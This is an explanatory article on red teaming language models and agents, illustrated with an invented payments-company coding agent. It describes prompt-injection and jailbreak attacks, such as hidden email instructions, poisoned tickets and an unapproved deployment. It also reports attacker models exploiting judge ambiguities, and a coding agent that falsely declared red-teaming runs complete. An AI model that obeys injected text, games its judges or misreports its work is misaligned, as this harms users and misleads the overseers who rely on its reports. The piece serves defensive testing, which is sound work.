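# Red teaming large language models for trustworthiness and high-stakes software tasks

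## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs or situations that make the model, or the system built around it, behave unacceptably. Red teamers work on behalf of the people responsible for the model. They may be employees of its developer, outside specialists, paid crowdworkers or members of the public, and they often use other language models to help. The failures they look for range from abusive replies and leaked personal data to a software agent deleting the wrong database. The term comes from the military and computer security.

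### The model and the system around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Further training makes it more likely to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The model usually chooses fragments partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and one good answer is only weak evidence that the model will answer well again.

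Few people use a language model on its own. A company that builds a product with a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. The company may also add filters that block some inputs or outputs, a search step that fetches documents for the model to read, and tools that let the model query a database or send an email. Testers call the thing they test the target, and they have to specify whether it is the model alone or the whole system.

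Whether a red team tests a model alone or the whole product affects what it can find. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft operation that found a weakness in an outdated video-processing component. A malicious file could let an attacker reach the service's internal resources, and the language model had no part in the weakness. Conversely, an attack that works on a bare model may fail against a product with a good filter in front of it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice focuses far too much on the model. It recommends that red teams start while a project is still an idea, when someone can ask whether it needs AI at all.

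A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. The software that supplies its context, tools and permissions is called the harness. When a programmer asks an ordinary chatbot to fix a bug, it suggests a fix and the programmer decides what to do with it. A coding agent edits the project's files itself, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, so it can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it writes. In a hypothetical example, a payments company uses a coding agent to maintain the service that issues refunds. The agent can read and edit the company's code and run its tests, and an engineer approves each change before it goes live.

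### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar and colleagues recount that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) date the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found.

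Two experiments in 2022 set the pattern for red teaming language models. One of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), replaced the human tester with a second model. This model wrote questions for the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a classifier (a program trained to recognise offensive text) marked the answers. Half a million questions, written without any examples to copy, drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7 per cent. Training the question-writing model to provoke such replies raised the share above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of its questions then contained the same word because it kept exploiting one weakness. In other runs, the chatbot repeated passages of memorised training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own.

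For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and make it behave badly. They published the 38,961 attacks. They didn't define harm for the workers, who saw two replies at each turn and picked the worse one. The harms ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. About 80 per cent of the attacks came from some 50 workers, so the collection probably reflects the habits of a few persistent people more than the range of things that can go wrong.

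A public exercise followed at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people tested eight models on 21 topics over two and a half days. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, concluded that outside testers could find problems of bias, discrimination and privacy as well as security. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection, which complicated the analysis.

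Those exercises are now dated, as are the models they tested. Later exercises became more procedural and then moved on to agents. At DEF CON 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). That autumn, a pilot linked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology enrolled 457 participants to attack three models, as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gave 22 models simulated tools and invited participants to make the models misuse them. By March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues had reported 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models of the previous year in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The models worked as tool-using, coding and computer-operating agents, and all 13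 failed at least some of the time.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. They object that the order's definition does not specify which flaws count, who should look for them or what happens to the results. The definition would also cover almost any test, including three with different purposes.

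A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. It can only measure harms that its writers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, wanted to test a model that might be unusually persuasive. No existing benchmark covered the danger they had in mind, so they connected the model to speech software and examined whether the combined system could run a telephone scam from end to end. This kind of red teaming takes more human effort than a benchmark and gives less comparable results. Red teaming can also supply material for benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 successful attacks from their contest into a benchmark, which they plan to refresh through further contests because stored attacks go out of date. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation makes red teaming harder to distinguish from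 benchmarking. A program that replays thousands of old attacks against a new model is, for most purposes, running a benchmark.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a computer system to prove that an intruder could. Clients pay for this proof because a list of possible weaknesses does not show that anyone can use them. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) keeps the requirement for proof but describes a failure that a conventional test would miss. Someone plants text where a company's AI assistant for sorting security alerts will later read it, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert that a human analyst should have seen. Nobody has stolen a password or altered a database. The paper would widen the term "penetration" to include this, provided that there is a feasible route for an adversary and a stated threat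 model, meaning an account of who might cause harm, with what access and effort, and to what. Red teaming is broader still, because it also covers failures with no adversary behind them.

An audit checks a system or an organisation against a standard, for example whether a company keeps its logs for the required period. A system can pass an audit and still fail badly in a way the standard's writers didn't foresee. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from older security work that people who mistake red teaming for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems plausible, because people who expect to be assessed have a reason to withhold problems.

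### Attackers and ordinary users

A red teamer plays a role, which need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who emails a person whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail. Hidden instructions in the email lead the assistant to put a malicious link in its summary. In another of their operations, testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or talked about self-harm, and watched how a chatbot answered. These users want nothing improper, so a filter for hostile inputs would not flag their messages.

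They judge that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and they complain that most research assumes an attacker. The DEF CON results support this view. Participants could get false answers by speaking with authority on a subject or by volunteering personal details and preferences, as many people do when they only want a chatbot's help. In the invented payments company, an outsider might hide instructions in a bug report, but an engineer in a hurry might also ask the agent to clear out old records without saying which ones are still in use.

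### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because this training makes unwanted replies less likely but doesn't rule them out. The knowledge or skill is still in the model, and the attacker looks for a framing in which the model won't refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long input will elicit it. They also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, and they suspect that this may make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

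Prompt injection works because a language model, unlike most programs, doesn't keep commands apart from data. It receives the system prompt, the user's message and any documents it has fetched as one run of text, and relies only on its training to distinguish instructions from the rest. In direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal a confidential system prompt. This can overlap with a jailbreak, but the user is overriding the developer's instructions for one product, and the same behaviour may be harmless in another.

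In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a code file, and the model follows them. The attacker may never touch the system, and the victim is the user. In one contest scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a person asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A spoofed marketing message leads the assistant to mark an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks normal. Most scenarios in the contest required the model to hide the harmful act from the user as well as carry it out. Contestants could see the whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers seldom can, so the contest is better evidence of what attacks are possible than of how often they happen.

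Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. Allahbakhsh and colleagues apply this older term to AI agents. The agent's account is valid and its tools work as designed, so access controls alone may not detect the misuse.

### Breaking trustworthiness into properties

Vieira (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy Software*, separates trust, a person's reliance on a system to behave as expected, from trustworthiness, the degree to which the system deserves that reliance. Nobody can test trustworthiness directly. Vieira breaks it into requirements such as security, reliability, privacy, robustness to unexpected inputs, and compliance with law and ethics, and names fairness among the qualities developers have to maintain. For language models, it makes sense to add staying within the task, because an agent, unlike a conventional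 program, chooses its own steps and can choose ones that nobody asked for.

Each property gives the tester something definite to look for. All the failures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Property | What counts as a failure | Example from the invented refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone without authority gains data or control | Text in an outsider's bug report leads the agent to weaken a login check |
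| Privacy | Personal or confidential information reaches the wrong people | The agent writes customers' card numbers to a log that all staff can read |
| Fairness | A feature that should not matter changes a decision | The agent's new fraud rule delays refunds to customers with foreign names |
| Reliability | The result is wrong, or varies when it should not | A faulty retry pays some customers twice |
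| Staying within the task | The system does something the person did not ask for | An engineer asks for a new date format and the agent also raises the refund limit |

These properties can conflict. In tests by Ganguli and colleagues, the models that were hardest to attack generated sixteen replies and offered the ones a scoring model rated least harmful, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. A tester who measured only resistance to attack would give the highest score to a coding agent that refused every task.

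### What makes a software task high-stakes

The same model can be safe enough for one job and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records, and Vieira weights each requirement by whether lives, private data or money depend on the software. In coding work, the stakes depend mainly on the privileges of the model or its code, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how many people it would affect, and how much human review there is to catch it.

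Payments software has permission to move money, and money sent to the wrong account may not be recoverable. A fault also repeats with every transaction until someone notices. In medical software, a single wrong dose can permanently harm a patient. Infrastructure code, which engineers use to set up servers, networks and access rules automatically, often has very wide privileges. One wrong line can expose or shut down every machine the code controls, and the customers of a bank or power company would be affected immediately.

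Review is the easiest of the four to overestimate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list human confirmation of high-impact decisions among the defences, but it helps only if the human can see what happened. Dziemian and colleagues observe that the logs of an agent's actions are so long and complex that people can hardly inspect them, and that users tend to read only the final message. At the invented payments company, an engineer who reads the code before approving it is much more likely to stop a bad change than one who reads only the agent's account of it. If the company lets the agent release its own work overnight, nobody reviews the change before release.

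## Choosing what to test and defining success

A red team can't try every input, so it has to decide what to look for. It first lists the harms that would matter to the company and to the people its product affects. The team then works out the routes by which each harm could occur, and ranks them by how much damage they would do and how easily someone could follow them. Next, it writes a success criterion, which defines which of the target's behaviours count as failures. The team should do all of this before the first test, because people who write the criterion after seeing the results can unintentionally loosen it so that a disappointing result counts as a pass.

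Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters* and found a similar sequence, in which testers form hypotheses about the risks before designing attacks. But the work often started too late to have much effect. In 11 of the interviews, practitioners described red teaming that began only after developers had finished the software, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. In one case, testers got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system, and their managers ordered them to stop because they wanted the defending team to win.

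The invented payments company can plan earlier than that. Its coding agent reads issue tickets, which customers as well as staff can file to report faults or request changes. The agent edits the company's code repository, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer reviews. It can read a copy of the customer records to reproduce faults. It also holds a deployment token, a credential that releases code to the live service. Company policy requires an engineer to approve every release, but the token works without that approval.

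### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scheme that Microsoft's red team developed over more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It breaks a failure into five parts. The system is the whole model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate, hostile or not. The tactics, techniques and procedures (a phrase from computer security) describe the attack in increasing detail, from its broad stages to the exact steps needed to reproduce it. The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

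In their example of the scammer's email, the system is the assistant that summarises the user's mail, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is the model's difficulty telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the malicious link in the summary, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it.

Writing down the parts separately helps the team see what it still has to decide. A link in a summary does no damage until someone clicks it, so the team has to decide whether the link alone counts as a failure. It probably should, because whether a particular user clicks reveals little about the assistant. A different actor could also exploit the same weakness for another purpose, such as hiding an urgent message, and the team may want to test for that too.

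Bullwinkel and colleagues start planning with impact, the last element in the scheme, because this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. A team that starts from a catalogue of known attacks will learn which ones work, but may end up with a long list of successful attacks that nobody at the company needs to act on. Starting from the harm also reveals ways it can occur without an attack, such as through an engineer's ambiguous request.

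The drawback is that a team can only work back from harms it has thought of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the main aim of red teaming as seeing a system's entire "harm surface", which a list written in advance is unlikely to cover. Even experienced teams have to revise their lists. In June 2026, after 12 months of red teaming deployed agents, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail. It therefore makes sense to reserve some testing time for open exploration and add any new harms to the list.

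### What the target can do

Red teams can skip tests for harms that the target isn't capable of causing. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of malicious instructions disguised in an encoding. A large model may be able to decode and follow them, but testing this attack on a small model that can't decode them would waste effort. A small model may also contain too little information about chemical or biological weapons to need an assessment of that risk.

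For agents, the tools matter as much as the model. The automated red team in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) first identifies which tools an agent has. If the agent has no tool for retrieving documents, the red team sends at most one light probe for instructions hidden in retrieved documents. An inventory of tools goes out of date quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends repeating the red teaming whenever the model, the tools or the prompts change. When the invented payments company gave its agent a deployment token, it created a new harm to test for without changing the model.

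Tests of the model alone miss faults elsewhere in the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which an eavesdropper could partly reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using only the lengths of the text fragments sent. The fault was in how the replies were transmitted, and only a safer transmission method could fix it. In one of Microsoft's own operations, testers discovered the names of a system's internal functions, used indirect prompt injection to get the model to write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model's replies would have found the script but could not have shown that the rest of the system would let it reach the data.

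They suggest planning pessimistically, by assuming that a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output and can reveal any private information in its input. This lets a team look for dangerous combinations before anyone has found a way to make the model misbehave. The payments agent reads tickets from strangers, can see customer records and can release code. Each may be acceptable by itself, but together they mean that a stranger's ticket could lead to a leak or an unauthorised release.

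### Success criterion, goals and conditions

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues give a formal version of the threat model. They write it for jailbreaks as a set of three items, (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the success criterion. Given a request and the target's response, it returns 1 if the response is unacceptable and 0 if it isn't.
- *D* is a probability distribution over goals, the harmful things an attacker might want from the target. It specifies which goals are in scope and how much weight each has.
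- *C* is the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, and which methods are allowed.

These items define the quantity a red team is trying to measure. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, it is the probability that *s* = 1 when someone draws a goal at random from *D* and pursues it under conditions *C*. If any item is missing, an attack success rate has no clear meaning.

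The criterion *s* is the ideal verdict, such as the one a panel of experts would reach after reading the company's policy carefully. The judge that marks the results only approximates *s* and makes mistakes. People can identify those mistakes only if someone has first written down what the judge is supposed to detect.

A criterion can be precise and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Any judge could apply this rule perfectly, but the results would have nothing to do with safety. In practice, one expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. This test has a similar problem, because a reply can do harm without using any of the listed terms. For the payments agent, "writes insecure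 code" is too vague to apply consistently. "Writes code containing the word *password*" is easy to apply, but it doesn't identify insecure code. A better criterion is that an account without permission to approve refunds can now approve one.

Badly chosen goals can make a result misleading even when the success criterion is sound. In 2024, Chu and colleagues published 160 "harmful" prompts for comparing jailbreaks, with ten in each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts succeeded on the first attempt without any jailbreak, and in some categories the share was 80 per cent or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that several in the adult-content category were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions on adult websites work. Answering them would not violate the policies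 under any reasonable reading.

They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have violated the policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two clearly broke no rule. Many prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't ask it to do so. In the sample answers Chu and colleagues had published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken them as evidence that the models were breaking OpenAI's explicit ban.

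The verdicts on individual prompts are debatable, as the seven borderline cases show, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. But the fault was in the prompts, so the same set would give the same kind of misleading result on a current model. A team can avoid this by writing out what a compliant response to each proposed goal would look like and checking that it would meet the success criterion. The team should also consider where its goals come from, because results for goals sampled from what people actually ask the deployed system give some indication of how often it fails in use, while results for invented goals apply only to those goals.

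### Five harms for the payments agent

A plan for the payments agent might contain the following five harms, in order of priority. The whole table is invented.

| Harm | Actor | Route | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | An outsider who files a ticket | Hidden instructions in the ticket lead the agent to copy records out of their store | A fake record that the testers planted appears in a pull request, a log or an outgoing network request |
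| Unapproved code goes live | An engineer who wants a fix before morning | The agent uses its deployment token instead of waiting for review | The deployment log shows a release with the agent's token and no earlier approval by an engineer |
| A permission check stops working | An outsider who files a ticket | The ticket describes the check as a fault, and the agent removes it | On a test copy of the service, an account without refund rights can approve a refund |
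| Customers receive refunds twice | An engineer who asks for fewer failed refunds | The agent adds a retry that repeats payments that had already gone through | On a test copy, one refund request produces more than one payment |
| Some customers wait longer because of their names | An engineer who asks for a fraud rule | The agent's rule treats foreign names as a warning sign | Two refund requests that are identical except for the name get different decisions |

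The leak comes first because any customer can file a ticket and nobody can take back a leaked record. The unapproved release comes next because it would skip the review that might catch the other faults. Another company could reasonably choose a different order, since the ranking is a judgement about consequences. The people who would have to deal with those consequences should help decide the ranking.

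A tester can check every criterion in the table against a log or a running copy of the service, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. Under the first criterion, the agent fails if it tries to send out a planted record, even if a network filter blocks the request. That rule suits a test of the agent, but a team testing the company's defences as a whole would count only records that got out. Similarly, the last three criteria apply to a change as the agent proposes it, before an engineer can reject it. The team can choose either version of these criteria, as long as it does so before testing and states its choice in the report.

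### Access

Testers might have only the public interface, or they might also see internal documents and source code, or even the model's weights (its learned parameters). The threat model is the natural starting point for deciding how much access to give them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests asking whether the attacker can only send messages as a user, or can also alter what the agent's tools return or write to its memory. To show that an outsider could cause a leak at the payments company, a tester should ultimately have to cause one through a ticket.

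A red team with two weeks can't match an attacker who has months, but extra access can make up for some of the missing time. For the most demanding tests, which imitate well-resourced states, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends giving red teams insider credentials, physical access to facilities and detailed knowledge of the system. An ordinary company can do the equivalent by letting testers read internal documents to find a promising route, then having them confirm it using only what an outsider would have.

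Access to the weights lets testers calculate which change to an input would best provoke a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well or better, and they recommend trying simple methods first. Most commercial systems also don't expose their weights. For the payments company, a list of everything the deployment token can do would probably be more useful than the weights.

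### Testers and their instructions

Security engineers are the obvious choice for finding leaked credentials and missing permission checks, but they may not notice that a refund breaks the company's accounting rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on subject experts in several operations because neither their own staff nor a language model could judge the output reliably, particularly in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a programme built around outside experts for similar purposes.

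Experts cannot replace the people a system affects. Ren and colleagues describe a company that had psychologists advise on a therapy chatbot it was developing. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but they often confused or annoyed users when a chatbot sent them. Few testers in the study drew on any research with users, and when interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One company recruited users, but chose aggressive ones to play attackers. The payments company could ask customers who have had trouble getting a refund, since they know about failures that an engineer might never see.

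Working closely with the developers can also narrow what testers look for. One tester told Ren and colleagues that people who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults they would expect from that training, and become less creative. This is a reason to have at least some testers work without the internal documents.

Instructions also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The model then wrote and refined 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran them against five models. A judge model marked the 20,812 usable replies. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on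 average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. So if a red team reports few failures of a certain kind, its instructions may be part of the reason.

More detailed instructions didn't always help. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, 13.9 per cent of attempts succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named a specific, severe example. Attempts also succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1 per cent) than when they didn't (18.7 per cent). The second result is weaker evidence because the definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which differed in other ways. The researchers found the same main patterns when they used an unnamed frontier model as attacker or target, but they did not test human red teamers, who may respond differently.

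The success criterion should still be specific, and the judge needs all of it. Testers can work from a broader brief, and a team can give different testers different briefs to widen the search.

### Budget and stopping rule

A budget limits the testers' effort by capping attempts, money or time. The exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) limits the number of attack strategies and the conversational turns for each, and measures how soon an attack first succeeds. This distinguishes a target that fails immediately from one that fails only after long effort.

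*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting it with the results, because tests with different numbers of attempts measure different risks. A single attempt might represent a careless user, and a thousand might represent a determined attacker who uses a program to automate them.

The stopping rule depends on what the team wants to know. The automated red team in *Securing the AI Agent* stops looking for a type of failure once it has confirmed one instance. This avoids unnecessary tests if the aim is to show that the failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure occurs. To measure that, the team has to complete a fixed number of tests regardless of the results.

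Without an explicit rule, automated testers may give up early. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports on 216 red-teaming runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 92 of them, the agent declared its work complete although the program that checked its results had confirmed no success. In 88 of those 92 runs, the agent stopped before using up its budget, typically with about two-fifths of it unspent. Counting these runs as clean results would have overstated the safety of the targets.

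Even a properly completed set of tests with no failures supports only a limited claim. Kaur (2026) shows how to calculate the limit in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a target fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 tests. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent requires roughly 3,000 tests. The tests must be independent and representative of the conditions in question, so 299 slight rewordings of one ticket count as far fewer than 299 tests.

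When failures are rare, designing a better test is often more efficient than running more weak ones. Kaur imagines a skilled campaign that would provoke a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe system failed on one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable system on one in two thousand, a fixed list of questions would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. These rates are illustrative, and a real team would seldom know its own. A campaign that succeeded equally often against acceptable and unsafe systems would provide no evidence about which kind it was testing, however high its attack success rate.

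## Producing the tests and running them safely

Once a team has a plan, it needs inputs that might make the target fail. For the payments agent, these would be tickets from outsiders and requests from engineers. Experts can write them by hand, or the team can invite a crowd to attack the target or replay a library of stored tests. The team can also use an attacker model, a language model that writes tests and adapts them to the results. The tests need to run somewhere isolated, because a successful test produces the behaviour the team is worried about.

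### Experts working by hand

An expert who notices something odd in a reply can follow it up, and may find a kind of failure that nobody had listed. But experts are expensive and slow. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for information security in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, or fewer than two per researcher per day.

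MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) lists the targets as Meta's Llama language model, a platform for developing AI models, a security product and a generator of video avatars. The testers got these systems to give false information, reveal private data and help plan cyberattacks. One participant recalled that prompts in several languages other than English worked especially well against Llama, a weakness that a team of English speakers would have missed. The testers also found that some categories in NIST's list of AI risks were too unclear to use.

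NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but didn't publish it. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). Others blamed the change of government, relying on participants' accounts, some of them anonymous. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 findings were or how many were variants of one another.

### Crowds and public exercises

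A crowd brings more ideas and patience than a small team can, but some of its attacks are more useful than others. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rarely true. This finding comes from *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by CAISI, the NIST centre that helped to analyse the contest. An organiser who wants attacks for later use should therefore include at least one hard-to-beat target.

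The number of participants is a poor measure of how thoroughly they searched. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a public website where people try to defeat protected language models. The median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698. About 41 per cent of users never solved a challenge.

Organisers have to pay for prizes, a platform and people to settle disputes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so the collection probably contains more short attacks than it would without that prize. A contest can also only test what its organisers are willing to expose. The payments company couldn't let strangers attack an agent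 that holds real customer records, and a simulated version might lack a serious fault that the real agent has.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It examines whether such events protect the public or merely use it as a resource, and who gets to decide what counts as a problem.

### Fixed libraries, garak and PyRIT

A fixed library of prompts is the easiest source of tests. A team can rerun the same prompts after every update to see whether an old fault has returned. garak, an open-source scanner supported by Nvidia, works largely this way. Its probes supply the attacks, its generators connect to the target, and its detectors check the output for signs that an attack worked. garak was first released in 2023 and reached version 0.17.0 in September 2026.

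PyRIT is an open-source toolkit for building tests, which Microsoft released in February 2024. Testers combine its stored prompts with converters that change a prompt's form, strategies for conducting a conversation with the target, and scorers that grade the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it heavily in their own operations, where people choose the goals and interpret the results. PyRIT suits a team that has a particular harm in mind and someone who can write the code to test for it. For a quick survey of known weaknesses, garak is more suitable.

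Neither tool removes the need to check results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used garak's detectors to score attacks on goals that its attacker model hadn't trained for. It acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better, but judging whether the outputs were really harmful required specialists.

A fixed library can also make a weak target look strong. Nasr and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools. The benchmark's fixed attack template succeeded in none of the scenarios, while a program that adapted its attacks succeeded in 75 per cent, typically after about 58 attempts.

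The problem grows as models improve. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a collection from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, it resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of attacks. A team that ran only the older collection would have missed these failures.

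### How an attacker model adapts

An attacker model tries something, looks at what happened and changes its approach. In an invented test of the payments agent, the loop could work like this:

1. **Choose a goal.** A program picks a harm from the plan, such as a leak of customer records, and fixes where the attack may go. Here the attacker may write only the text of a ticket.
2. **Write a test.** The attacker model drafts a ticket.
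3. **Run the target.** The program files the ticket in a fresh copy of the company's system, and the agent works on it as usual.
4. **Judge the result.** A second program searches the pull request, the logs and the outgoing network requests for the planted fake record. It also rejects any test that broke the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
5. **Store what happened.** The program saves the ticket, the verdict and the agent's actions. Perhaps the agent ignored the ticket's instructions but opened the customer records while investigating it.
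6. **Try again.** The attacker model reads this history and writes a ticket that builds on the partial success.

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent, to refine its attacks in a loop. It saves a draft attack in a file, runs it against the target, and uses the target's actions and a judge's feedback to revise the draft. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, they compared this approach with the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could learn from earlier attempts broke the target on more tasks, and its lead generally grew with the number of attempts.

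After each search, training also adjusts GPT-Red's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely, while the target models learn to resist. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the corresponding training stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Most companies can't afford that, but they can run the loop with an existing model or train a small one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used an open model with eight billion parameters, though it tested the result against only three targets and didn't specifically train it to attack in languages other than English. Other systems specialise in software. ASTRA tests AI coding assistants, and RedCodeAgent tests agents that run code.

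The loop optimises for whatever the judge rewards, including attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In one of Wallace and colleagues' tests, the target was told not to use pictograms or similar symbols. An attacker model asked it to answer in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. They report that their attacker models often exploited such ambiguities. A person therefore needs to read a sample of the successes, especially when the success rate suddenly rises.

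### Why the loop repeats itself

When an attacker model finds a ticket that works, a slightly altered copy is likely to work too, while a new idea will probably fail. Training that rewards only success therefore favours copies, and the attacker may produce thousands of successful attacks that exploit a single weakness, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did.

A reward for diversity makes copies less valuable. In a simple version, the reward for each test is

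*r* = *s* × (1 − *m*)

where *s* is the success criterion's verdict (1 or 0) and *m* measures how similar the test is to the closest success already in store, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With invented numbers, a successful near-copy with *m* = 0.95 earns 0.05, while a success by a different route with *m* = 0.2 earns 0.8. Multiplying by *s* means that an unusual test earns nothing unless it works. Otherwise the attacker could collect rewards for novel nonsense.

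Similarity is hard to measure. Two tickets can share almost no words and still exploit the same fault, so a measure based on wording would reward the attacker for paraphrasing. For the payments agent, it would make more sense to compare what it did, such as which files it opened and where the fake record appeared.

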